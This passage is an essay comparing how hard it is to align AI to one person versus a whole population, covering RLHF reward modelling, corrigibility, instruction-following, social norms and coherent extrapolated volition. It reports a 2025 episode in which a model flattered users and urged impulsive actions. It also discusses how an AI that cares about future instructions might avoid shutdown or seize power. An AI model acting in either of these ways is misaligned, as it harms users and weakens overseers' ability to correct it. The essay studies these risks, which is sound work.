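# Is it easier to align an AI to one person than to a population?

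## What is being compared, and what "easier" can mean

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want or value. A system's alignment target is whatever it should act in accordance with, which may be one person's preferences or those of a whole population. Researchers often treat the single person as the simple case and assume that difficulties begin when several people disagree. Whether they are right depends partly on how people answer questions about what they want, and partly on what "easier" means.

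*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers train AI assistants, compares two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. Both give much the same advice, but one is blunt and the other is gentle. The blunt reply tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The gentle reply calls the stress a normal reaction, then suggests a quick run-through, one or two points to get across, and rest.

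If an assistant serves only one person, Ines, the best reply depends on whether she finds sympathy comforting or cloying. If a company is choosing the default reply for everyone who will ever type that message, Ines's taste hardly matters. The company needs to know how tastes vary across millions of people and which single reply works best for them overall.

AI companies have to align a model to individual users and to their whole user population at once. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats replies to a message that many people send as "more like policies than individual choices". It also lets users turn on extremely blunt feedback, which is off by default. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), published when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, conceded that "a single default can't capture every preference".

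### How assistants learn what people prefer

Developers infer many of the preferences an assistant should follow from people's choices, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert divides it into three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect human choices by having annotators, often paid workers, read a prompt with two candidate responses and pick the better one. They use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which response people prefer by giving each response a single score. Third, the assistant writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. If annotators mostly picked the gentle reply to the panicking speaker, the assistant becomes gentler with panicking speakers,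 and probably with people who are panicking about other things.

RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers, and Lambert describes the role of RLHF and related methods as shaping style and other subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A preference for bluntness or gentleness is of this kind. The leading companies also still use human choices. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks for which the company engages crowd workers.

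The usual reward model rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the most common basis for training one:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, and σ turns the gap between them into the probability that a person picks A. That probability is 50 percent when the gap is 0, about 73 percent when it is 1, and about 88 percent when it is 2.

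This makes four assumptions about the chooser, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, a single score captures everything the chooser cares about in a response, only the difference between scores affects the choice, and it doesn't matter which annotator is choosing. Real choosers violate these assumptions. Their preferences can be circular when different qualities dominate different comparisons, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out, and annotators differ from one another.

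The scores also have no natural zero or unit. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, and the unit depends on how consistently the person chooses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) models each annotator's choice as that annotator's own score for each response plus a random disturbance, and a larger disturbance makes the choice closer to a coin flip. So if Ines picks the blunt reply 88 percent of the time and her neighbour picks it 73 percent of the time, we cannot tell from the formula whether Ines cares more or just answers more consistently. This doesn't affect the ranking of Ines's own options, but it matters when somebody has to weigh her wishes against her neighbour's.

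Standard practice pools everyone's choices and fits one score per response. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) explains that when one user wants formal answers and another wants casual ones, the two scores come out nearly equal and the model satisfies neither user. The split can also be uneven. If 60 percent of users would pick a gentle reply over a blunt one 88 percent of the time, and the other 40 percent would pick the blunt one just as reliably, the gentle reply wins about 58 percent of all comparisons. That corresponds to a gap of about 0.3 between the two scores, while each user's own choices correspond to a gap of about 2, in one direction or the other. The pooled scores may be a sound guide to the default, since the gentle reply suits more people, but they misdescribe what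 every user wants. For this reason, some researchers build personalised reward models, in which some part is fitted to one user's own choices.

### What one recorded answer contains

Suppose Ines is shown several replies and picks the gentle one. Her answer mixes three things. The first is what the population shares; perhaps most people like some warmth when they are frightened. The second is how Ines consistently differs from everyone else; she may want things blunter than most people do, and would again next week. The third is occasion noise, the variation in one person's answers to the same question from one time to another. Perhaps she was tired, or read the gentle reply first.

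One answer per person cannot distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency within each person. Suppose a thousand people each choose once between a blunt reply and a softer one, and they split evenly. They might be five hundred people who always want bluntness and five hundred who never do, or a thousand people with no settled view who each answered at random. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled answers gives the two replies equal scores either way. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of preferences among differing annotators, and that researchers need rankings of three or more responses. A simpler remedy is to ask the same people the same question again. Widely used RLHF datasets seldom allow this because the same respondent rarely rates the same output twice, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri,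 Choi and colleagues, 2026) observes.

Which parts count as signal depends on the target. If the target is the population's average, the signal is the shared part, and Ines's stable difference adds only a little to the spread around it. If the target is Ines, the signal includes both the shared part and her stable difference. Occasion noise is a nuisance in both cases, and much of the comparison depends on how large it is relative to the other two parts. Statisticians express these sizes as variances. One person is the more demanding target in one respect, because Ines's preference includes both what she shares with other people and her own difference, which can be learned only from her answers.

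This division needs two qualifications. First, what people share can be a bias, an error that most of them make in the same direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of annotators who reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. If most annotators do this, averaging their choices keeps the error. Second, a stable difference between people may have nothing to do with preference. Ghafouri and colleagues consider an instruction to pick the more helpful response, which one annotator reads as the more informative and another as the more emotionally supportive. Both could answer with perfect consistency and still disagree because they interpreted the instruction differently.

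### Five senses of "easier"

"Easier" could mean that an alignment target is better defined, more reliably measurable, more stable, or harder to manipulate, or that aiming at it serves the people concerned well. People comparing alignment to one person with alignment to many often shift between these senses.

A target is well defined if there is a fact about which reply it favours before anyone tries to find out. RLHF assumes there is. Ghafouri and colleagues set out its unstated assumptions: each person has a preference about the response, the task captures that preference, and combining the answers recovers the true signal when people disagree. They accept these assumptions when one response is clearly better, but doubt them on value-laden questions, because people may construct a preference while answering. For a population, somebody must also choose a rule for combining answers, and different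 rules can pick different winners. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference learning applies the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how well they do on average against the others, so a company that uses standard preference learning has adopted a voting rule even if it never chose one.

A more practical issue is how many answers it takes to learn the preferences the AI should be aligned to. A population has the advantage of providing more answers. Users in PRISM, a dataset that researchers often use to study individual preferences, contributed only 5.7 conversations each on average, by Lee and colleagues' count. But Ines can tell the assistant that she wants it to be blunt, while a population can't state what it wants so directly.

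Even an exact measurement of preferences can go out of date. Ines may want gentleness during a bad month and bluntness afterwards. A default based on a population's average could stay the same over that period even if thousands of people's preferences changed in ways that cancelled out. Ghafouri and colleagues go further, describing human preference as a moving target that is partly formed by asking about it.

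Manipulation can come from the people answering or from the system that learns from them. When many annotators train one model, each has an incentive to misreport. Someone who wants the default slightly blunter, for example, does best by claiming to want it much blunter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive this incentive from their voting result, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists strategic reporting among the known weaknesses of Bradley-Terry training when preferences differ between groups. If Ines's answers steer only her own assistant, she has nobody to outvote, but an assistant that learns from her approval can gain it by flattering her.

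A company can measure what users approve of and still serve them badly, as OpenAI found in 2025. On April 25 it released an update to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt the new version was slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked it, and OpenAI followed the users' response. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The trial may well have been right about what the users liked, but giving them more of it was bad for them.

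That episode involved a population's ratings, but a model trained only on Ines's ratings could learn to flatter her in the same way. OpenAI also found cases in which the assistant's memory of a particular user made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general.

So a target can be easier in one sense and harder in another. The gentle default might be easy to measure and stay the same for years, yet be wrong for Ines every time. Her request for bluntness is very clear, but bluntness might not help her at all on the night before the presentation.

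### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) draws the nearest established distinction, between direct and social alignment. A system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the person or organisation that creates, runs and controls it, whatever it does to anyone else. A system is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with those of society at large, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects.

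In one of their examples, the same system with the same effects can fail at alignment in different ways, depending on what its operator wants. Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If Mark learns of this and carries on, social alignment has failed, because the system is doing what he wants at other people's expense. If the polarisation dismays him, direct alignment has failed as well, because he gave the system a narrower goal than the one he had.

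Korinek and Balwit split direct alignment into determining the goal, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to carry it out. Social alignment has the same steps, but they see the key difference in the first, because determining the goal now involves everyone affected. They argue that the social problem would reduce to the direct one if society had a complete ranking of all the options and operated the system itself. Real societies agree on only some comparisons, and larger groups generally agree on fewer. This is a clear reason to expect a population to be harder, though it concerns only how well defined the target is, not the other four senses of "easier". It also depends on the single operator having goals that can be found, which Korinek and Balwit doubt at points. They note that human goals are often amorphous and that people's behaviour may not fit any consistent set of preferences.

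Their distinction is not quite the same as the one between one person and a population. If a company operates the assistant, direct alignment means serving the company, even when the company's aim is to please millions of users. An assistant that helps Ines write a cruel email matches her preferences but ignores the person who receives it. A default fitted to the average user has the same problem on a larger scale, because what the assistant does can harm people who never use it or rate its answers.

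Korinek and Balwit also suggest that social alignment may be harder to attain because a system's creator mainly wants it to do what the creator desires, and other people can become an afterthought. This problem comes from the creator's motives, so better measurement would not solve it. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats the question of whom a system is aligned for as one of governance, for institutions to work out. The comparison between one person and a population is narrower, because it concerns only which kind of alignment is harder to achieve. It does not settle whether an assistant ought to serve Ines, its users as a body, or everyone its answers affect, and a company might have excellent reasons to choose the harder target.

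## The case that one person is the easier target

The idea that one person is the simple case usually comes from how AI alignment is defined. In an influential definition on the podcast AXRP (2021), Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, said an AI has intent alignment if it is "trying to do what you want it to do". Within a few sentences he moved from "you" to "we" and then to humanity, contrasting its wish to flourish with a misaligned AI's pursuit of paperclips. His written definition, though, gives the AI a single operator, H, and compares the AI to a human assistant who is trying hard to do what H wants.

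By this definition, an assistant can be aligned and still get things wrong. If it buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, it is still trying to do what H wants. Learning more about H would make it a better assistant but no more aligned. Intent alignment therefore sets aside much of the measurement problem, for one person or for many. The definition still requires "what H wants" to refer to something, and Christiano considers that phrase even more problematic than "trying". For a population, it also requires a rule for combining what different people want.

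Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, distinguish four ways people can delegate tasks to AI systems: one human to one system ("single/single"), one human to several systems, several humans to one system, and several humans to several systems ("multi/multi"). Most researchers use "alignment" to mean the single/single case, which Critch and Krueger call "the first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI into society safely. They acknowledge that getting a system to do what even one human wants is still hard in many domains. But they think it is at least somewhat clear what alignment with one stakeholder means, and considerably less clear what alignment with several would mean.

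Their single human can also be an institution, if it is united and organised enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. They don't specify when an institution qualifies. A well-run firm might count as one stakeholder even though a couple who disagree might count as two.

### One person has nobody to disagree with

An assistant that serves only Ines can be as blunt as she likes. If she shares an assistant that has a single setting with a neighbour who wants a different level of bluntness, one of them will be disappointed, and somebody has to decide whose preference counts for more.

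Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, builds on this in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022). Humans are not aligned with each other at any level above the individual, he argues, so aligning an AI with "humans in general" will be very hard. In the discussion that followed, Miller made the stronger claim that no single agent can represent a group whose members' interests conflict. He excepted cases like choosing which side of the road to drive on, where everyone mainly wants the same answer as everyone else. (Voting paradoxes and Harsanyi's theorem, which derives a rule for adding up people's preferences from assumptions about rationality, both bear on whether he is right.)

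This argument applies whether the AI satisfies preferences or follows orders, because two people can want incompatible things or give incompatible commands. But it matters only where people have to share an outcome. Ines and her neighbour can resolve their disagreement about bluntness by each having a separate setting. They can't so easily settle whether an assistant should help Ines write a cruel email to her neighbour.

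Even with nobody to disagree with her, it may also be hard to find out what Ines wants. Miller's evidence that this is manageable is rather thin. He cites product recommendation engines, which already learn individuals' preferences pretty well. But an engine that predicts Ines's next purchase has only learned what she tends to buy, often by comparing her with similar customers. It doesn't know how she would want an assistant to handle her career or her mother. Andrew Critch, writing separately from Krueger, says preference learning is most likely to be used to model consumers just well enough to make products they want to use and advertisements they want to click on.

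### One person can be asked, and can correct the system as it acts

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, makes the most detailed case for relying on conversation in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Herd proposes making its central goal to follow the instructions of its principal, the human in charge. It should interpret instructions as the principal meant them and check before doing anything consequential.

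Herd uses a good employee as the model for an aligned AI. When first asked to prepare a set of reports, this employee confirms which reports they will prepare, where they will get the information and when they will finish. If told to increase sales of one product, they won't do it by taking customers from another of the company's products, because the boss might not want that. If told to create a European division, they bring the boss several possible plans before committing to one. Likewise, if Ines says she needs some rest, an AI should ask before it cancels all her appointments.

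Aligning an AI to Ines alone is attractive because nobody has to write down her values in advance. The AI needs a fair idea of what she means and of how unsure it is, and Ines can correct its misunderstandings as they come up. Herd thinks this could turn roughly correct alignment into something much better, if the AI gains abilities slowly enough for people to question it, shut it down and rebuild it. A population can't take part in this way. A company can survey its users, but it can't stop halfway through a task to ask a hundred million people what they meant. It can correct mistakes afterwards, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT‑4o, but that took days, and somebody at the company had to decide what the users' reactions meant overall.

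However, Ines can correct only the mistakes she notices. She will notice a reply that is too cold for her but may not notice one that flatters her. If the AI is deceiving her, asking it questions won't necessarily help. Herd lists deception among the problems his proposal leaves open. A year later, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he had become less confident that instruction-following would be easy but more confident that developers would try it, and he described it as already their main alignment target in practice.

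In *0. CAST: Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024), the opening post of a series, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that corrigibility should be an AI's only top-level goal. An AI is corrigible if it helps its principal to understand it, correct it and shut it down. An AI that also has other goals has a reason to resist correction whenever correction would interfere with those goals. Harms also thinks that a single simple property underlies obedience, caution, transparency and willingness to be modified.

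Harms argues that this is easier than aiming at human values because corrigibility is a fairly simple concept. People can learn to recognise it, and existing methods should be able to train AIs to imitate it, at least in familiar settings. An almost-corrigible AI might then help its makers make it fully corrigible, because it would have little interest in protecting its flaws. Harms has since withdrawn some of this. His mathematical measure of corrigibility failed, and in 2025 he published a list of serious flaws in the proposal, including in the idea that almost-corrigible AIs would drift towards full corrigibility. That October he told Robert Wiblin in a podcast interview that essentially nobody had tested the proposal with benchmarks or training runs. So there is some plausible reasoning, but very little experimental evidence, to support the claim that a correctable AI serving one person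 is easier to build than an AI serving human values.

### An order to stop has a clear author

When Ines tells her assistant to stop, it is clear who gave the order and fairly clear what she meant. If three in ten users of a shared system tell it to stop and the other seven tell it to carry on, it can't obey both groups. Following the majority is a poor rule if the minority has seen something dangerous.

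Herd considers this the critical advantage of serving an individual's stated wishes. In a later discussion he argued that one person's intent can include an explicit instruction to shut down for repairs, whereas humanity's intent will never be that specific unless an action is obviously disastrous. An AI that understood humanity well enough to foresee the disaster would already avoid the action.

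An order to stop is valuable because it works even when the AI is wrong about everything else. If an AI stops only when it infers that people want it to, the same bad inferences that cause trouble may also keep it from stopping. An AI that obeys the word "stop" needs to understand only that word and recognise one speaker.

Still, a large organisation's orders can also have a clear author, because it can appoint a safety officer and give that person the switch. Critch and Krueger's classification allows for this, since an institution can be a single stakeholder, and Harms wants a superintelligent AI to be corrigible only to "wise representatives". An order has a clear author when someone has the recognised authority to give it. A user already has that authority over her own assistant, whereas a population of users has to set it up.

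Building an AI that obeys the order is also harder than it sounds. Herd wants the AI to care about future instructions, because an AI focused only on today's instruction might prevent its principal from changing it. But an AI that wants to carry out future instructions has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't carry them out. Taken to an extreme, this goal might lead the AI to seize power to make sure it could obey every later command. Herd calls these problems nontrivial and hopes that people can solve them with the AI's help while it is still too weak for failures to be deadly.

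### Following instructions and satisfying preferences are different tasks

An AI that follows instructions doesn't need a deep understanding of what its principal wants. Herd says that it "just learns what you tend to mean by what you say". The good employee in his example may be certain that the boss badly wants a holiday but still won't arrange one without asking, whereas an AI meant to satisfy the boss's preferences might.

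Harms makes a similar distinction, arguing against Christiano that training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences won't automatically make it corrigible. The two goals may lead to the same behaviour most of the time, but to different behaviour when the person's orders are unwise or the AI believes it knows better.

This limits what the arguments for the single person can show. Having a clear author helps only with instructions. Ines has the authority to tell her assistant to stop, even if stopping is against her interests and she will regret it tomorrow. Being able to ask her questions and take corrections also helps mainly with instructions. Asking helps an AI satisfy her preferences only as far as she knows them and can put them into words. An assistant that obeys her request for bluntness the night before her presentation may still serve her badly. Only the absence of conflict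 between people helps equally with both tasks.

RLHF and personalised reward models, by contrast, try to infer preferences from choices. Even if Herd is right about instructions, a company could still find it harder to predict which reply Ines will prefer than which reply most people will prefer.

### Whether serving one person is part of serving many

Another argument is that one person can't be the harder target, because a population consists of individuals, and anyone who can serve a population must therefore be able to serve an individual.

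A commenter under Miller's post set out a version of this with three tasks:

- A: work out how to align an AGI with a single human.
- B: work out how to align an AGI with a group of humans.
- C: do B after completing A.

The commenter thought all three were hard, with B the hardest and A much harder than C. On this view, researchers should start with one person because most of the difficulty lies there. Miller agreed that B was the hardest, but he suspected that C was harder than A, because conflicts between people would remain after someone had solved the individual case. He wasn't sure that solving it would make the group problem much easier. In a separate discussion about aligning AI with animals as well as people, Miller guessed that alignment with one human would solve less than 20 percent of the problem of alignment with all humans, and supposed that his opponent would put the figure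 above 50 percent.

So both of them thought that one person was easier, but they disagreed about how much work would be left for the group. The logical argument supports their ranking if every good way of serving a group requires knowing what each member wants. Some ways do require this. For example, another participant in the discussion about animals suggested aligning many AIs with different randomly chosen people, having the AIs debate each other, and asking those people whether their AI had represented them adequately. This works only if the AIs can represent individuals. The argument also holds if serving a population means giving each member the reply that suits them personally.

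It fails if the aim is a single default reply, because a company can learn what a group prefers on average without learning much about anybody in it. Survey researchers do this deliberately when they ask embarrassing questions. Suppose 10,000 users answer whether they want blunt replies, and each tosses a coin in private first. Those who get heads answer truthfully. Those who get tails toss again and let the second toss choose the answer. If a share *q* of users really want bluntness, the share who say so will be about

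$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{4}$$

If 45 percent say they want bluntness, the company can estimate that about 40 percent really do, usually to within two percentage points. But if Ines says she wants bluntness, there is a one in three chance that she doesn't. The company would need to ask her many more questions to serve her as an individual.

Every version of the group problem does include one part of the individual problem, which is getting an AI to reliably pursue any chosen target. Many of Miller's critics seem to have meant this part. One of them compared debating whom AI should serve to arguing about where a rocket should go before anyone knows whether it will reach orbit or explode on the launch pad. Miller replied that people should certainly argue about it if most of humanity would enjoy watching the rockets rain fire on their enemies.

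A company has to make its AI reliable whether it aims at Ines or at the average user, so reliability doesn't make either of them the easier target, though the critic may be right that it is the most urgent problem. This shared problem may also explain why the commenter ranked A so far above C, because whichever target researchers attempt first will include the work of making an AI pursue any target, and will look harder than whatever they add afterwards.

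### Why Critch thinks the one-person case gets too much attention

Critch agrees that the single/single case is a good first step. But in *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety* (2020), he says about half of his motivation for writing came from a worry that progress on it won't be enough to protect humanity from extinction-scale risks.

Critch and Krueger expect that once one person or institution can delegate effectively to a powerful AI system, other people will want a share of the control. The system's creators may disagree over how to use it. They will also have a commercial reason to sell copies, and rival groups will try to build their own. The single/single case soon becomes a multi/multi case, with many systems that each serve their own users and that nobody designed to work together. As a small example of what can go wrong, Critch and Krueger point to the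 "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing traders' algorithms contributed to a sudden, severe fall in financial markets.

A breakthrough in serving individuals could therefore help researchers understand groups and still do harm, if companies release the results before anyone knows how to manage many such systems at once. Companies also have plenty of reasons to pay for this research themselves. Critch rated preference learning, which he classes as single/single, 1 out of 10 for its helpfulness to existential safety. He gave 7 to computational social choice, which studies algorithms for making group decisions. But he didn't rate research only by the number of people involved. He gave 8 to work on making AI systems' reasoning understandable to humans, also single/single, partly because institutions that can see how each other's AI systems work may find it easier to cooperate.

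In the comments, one reader objected that people already have ways of turning individual agency into collective decisions. Firms and governments could use aligned AI, and AIs that represent individuals could take part in markets and democracies. Critch and Krueger had considered a similarly optimistic view and offered some evidence for it. In 1987, countries agreed to stop producing the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant might just speed up whatever a society was already doing, including things that could destroy it. He wanted developers to build AI systems that fit into society from the start, so that outsiders can inspect how they work and see that their benefits are fair.

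## The case that a population is the easier target

The simplest reason to think that a population is the easier target is that there are more people to ask. A company can ask ten thousand people how blunt its default reply should be, but it can ask only Ines how blunt she would like her assistant to be. This argument comes from statistics and research on elections, not from work on AI. Other reasons come from work on social norms, much of it about AI, and from a 2004 proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do. The target in these bodies of work may be an average, a set of shared rules, or whatever humanity would agree on after reflection, and people who favour one often reject the others.

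### Quirks and passing moods cancel in an average

Suppose the ten thousand users each say how blunt they would like replies to be, on a scale from 0 to 10. If their lasting differences from the population's average and their moods on the day are independent from one user to the next, the typical error in the measured average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_m^2}{N}}$$

where σ_d is the typical size of the lasting differences, σ_m is the typical size of the moods, and N is the number of users. If the lasting differences are typically 3 points and the moods 1 point, the error is only about 0.03 points. To measure Ines's own wishes as precisely, the company would have to ask her about a thousand times, and she would have to forget her earlier answers each time.

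In *The Macro Polity* (2002), Robert Erikson, Michael MacKuen and James Stimson modelled American politics much as economists model a national economy, treating the electorate as a single actor that responds to what politicians and governments do. Their central thesis, as Erikson later summarized it in *Public Opinion at the Macro Level* (2012), was that American politics as a whole is more rational and predictable than anyone would guess from how little the average citizen knows about it. He also contrasted the accuracy of groups with the "erratic estimates" of their individual members.

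This claim is slightly weaker than it sounds, because Erikson compares the public's behaviour with what an observer might expect from voters' limited knowledge, rather than testing whether one citizen answers the same question less consistently than the whole electorate does. Political scientists also need to predict the aggregate because an election produces one result for everybody, whereas an assistant can give different people different replies.

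The main objection is that a well-measured average may describe nobody. If half the users in the example above wanted a bluntness of 2 and the other half wanted 8, the lasting differences would be 3 points. The company would know very precisely that the average was 5, but no user would want a 5. If Ines is one of those who want an 8, the default will always be 3 points too gentle for her. Her own answer on a single day, which her mood typically shifts by 1 point, would be a much better guide to what she wants than the average of ten thousand answers.

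A sensible company would notice the split and offer two settings, but it would then have to measure individuals again to find out which setting suits each user.

### What a society shares is easier to find out

Some features of a good reply don't depend on who Ines is. An assistant shouldn't invent facts for her slides, or send her employer a transcript of her panicking. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that standards like these should be the alignment target. They reject aligning an AI to either one person's preferences or everyone's preferences combined. They want the people an AI system affects to negotiate the norms of its role, and the system to follow those norms, as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road.

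For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest starting with the ideal of a good assistant, one that doesn't assume it knows what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It understands that a person's values can matter more than their immediate request. It also respects other people, so it might refuse to help Ines write the cruel email.

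Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that RLHF already aligns AI to a shared standard more than its usual description suggests. Annotators typically judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which reply they would like to receive themselves, so their choices are evidence about that standard.

A shared standard can conflict with an average of people's preferences. In one example, a company asks users whether they would enjoy an AI that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The company would build the AI if it just added up the answers, but it might give copyright holders a veto if it followed a norm of respecting ownership.

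They think norms are easier to work with for two main reasons. An AI can learn a limited set of constraints instead of inferring a huge number of preferences, and people can agree on rules without agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome. Ines and her neighbour might both accept that assistants shouldn't help people harass each other, even if they agree on little else.

Today's language models may also know many norms already. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, recall that AI safety researchers asked in 2016 how anyone could specify that a cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray mobile phones. A language model has learned this distinction from human writing, so a developer can simply tell it to behave as a human janitor would. Human writing contains plenty of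 evidence about what people expect from a janitor but very little about how Ines likes her assistant to talk to her. This is probably the best argument that a population's norms are easier to learn than one person's tastes.

Norms are also harder for one person to change. Leibo and colleagues define a norm as behaviour that people encourage through a widespread, customary pattern of approval and disapproval. One person alone can't change how strangers are supposed to treat each other, whereas two friends can decide at any time to take turns paying for dinner. So a shared standard of helpfulness should stay the same during Ines's bad month, even if her own wishes change.

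Still, norms may be less settled and less public than this suggests. Some are implicit, such as how close to stand in conversation, and people recognise violations without being able to state the rule. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, list five regularities that any theory of norms should explain, including that the content of norms is largely arbitrary and that norms can change rapidly.

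This later work is mainly a theory of human behaviour, although it models people's minds on language models. It proposes that people act by working out what someone like them does in a situation like this one, and that their tastes grow out of the culture around them. If this is right, even Ines's wish for bluntness comes partly from the culture she shares with other people. But Leibo and colleagues defend the theory mainly by arguing that it explains known facts more simply than its rivals, and they don't measure whether norms are more stable than individuals' preferences.

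None of this supports aiming at an average, or at a single set of values for everyone. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo and colleagues argue that societies contain fundamental disagreements and hold together because laws, courts and customs keep conflicts under control. They warn that a single standard for all situations could produce a "lowest common denominator" model that pleases nobody. Swearing may suit a comedy-writing app, for example, but not one that teaches kindergarteners. They compare society to a patchwork quilt, in which the patches are different communities' norms and the stitching is the methods by which people learn, adapt and resolve conflicts.

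On this view, a population has no single list of norms that a company can look up. The company has to work out which community's norms apply to each conversation, so it still needs to know something about the user and the setting.

A norm can also be widely shared and terrible. Leibo and colleagues give slavery as an example of a social order that people once considered appropriate. They also point out that norms can hide what people want. If it is bad manners to discuss politics, citizens may never find out how many others dislike their authoritarian government. An AI that learned this norm perfectly would help keep that dislike hidden.

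Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also note that many norms are oppressive. They therefore want AI systems to follow standards that people would accept in a fair negotiation, which may differ from the standards people follow now. This gives up some of the advantage, because a model can learn existing norms from what people write and do, but somebody has to hold the fair negotiation or predict its outcome.

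Finally, the norms for a good assistant leave many choices open, such as whether to be blunt or gentle the night before a presentation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, and treat this as a separate task from learning how to help. They even say that what it means to assist one person is "relatively clear", while assisting many people with conflicting values is "far less obvious". They favour shared norms because they think preferences are the wrong target, whether one person's or many people's.

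### Acting only where people would agree after reflection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), takes a different approach to what people share in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts, is box B. In principle, an AI could extrapolate further, to what Fred would want if he could also think faster and were more like the person he wishes he were.

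Fred's extrapolated wishes may still be a poor guide. They may be unpredictable, which Yudkowsky calls spread. They may also contradict each other, which he calls muddle. For example, Fred might not want a banana if he gets one tomorrow, but complain if he doesn't get one.

Yudkowsky proposes that the AI should extrapolate everyone's wishes, including how people would influence each other as they matured, and act where the extrapolated wishes agree. Strong, clear wishes count for more than weak or muddled ones, so a firm 10 percent of humanity might block a vague 60 percent. The AI needs more agreement to bring about a specific future than to rule one out. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop safely instead of guessing. He treated some of these details as provisional, and before finishing the essay he had decided that the rules about how much agreement the AI needs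 might not belong in its initial design.

A population can be the easier target because the AI doesn't have to predict everything about everyone. Yudkowsky suggests that it might predict some wishes shared by the whole planet with "much greater statistical reliability" than any one person's. For example, it might be 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree with some proposition after reflection, but have no idea whether a particular person will walk into a barbershop in Spokane five years from now. This extends the averaging argument to answers that nobody has given.

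Yudkowsky also expects people to agree more after reflection, because some disagreements rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. He thinks hatreds tend to cancel out because each side hates the other, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. These are reasonable guesses, but he presents no data for them.

His other argument is that starting with the population leaves more room to correct mistakes. If the AI begins with humanity's shared wishes, those wishes can later lead it to give each person control over their own life. If it begins by giving every individual their own wish, the programmers must first decide who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect each other. Yudkowsky thinks nobody could revise those rules afterwards, so a mistake about infants or people with Alzheimer's disease, for example, would be permanent.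 This reason for caution would apply even if individuals were much easier to understand.

The proposal would still be hard to carry out. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the idea, recommends it only for an extremely advanced AI whose developers are extremely confident that they can align it with complicated targets. The original essay describes what the AI should compute but not how. Until somebody can extrapolate even one person's wishes, nobody can check whether humanity's are more predictable.

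The proposal could also work as designed and still serve people badly. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, and that the AI's solution may not match any individual's best decision. He calls it "a real possibility" that 80 percent of people would vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. He considers adding a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the predicted outcome and stop the AI but not change the outcome.

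Leibo and colleagues object that the idea treats moral disagreements as misunderstandings that enough knowledge and thought would clear up. This is a fair criticism of the idea's optimism but a little unfair to its design, because the AI is supposed to leave people's options open where they would still disagree. An AI that does this may have very little to do, however. Arbital suggests that nearly all extrapolated humans might want not to be turned into paperclips. A superintelligent AI would do very well to know this, but it wouldn't help anyone decide how blunt to be with Ines.

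### Cederborg's objection: a group is a different kind of thing

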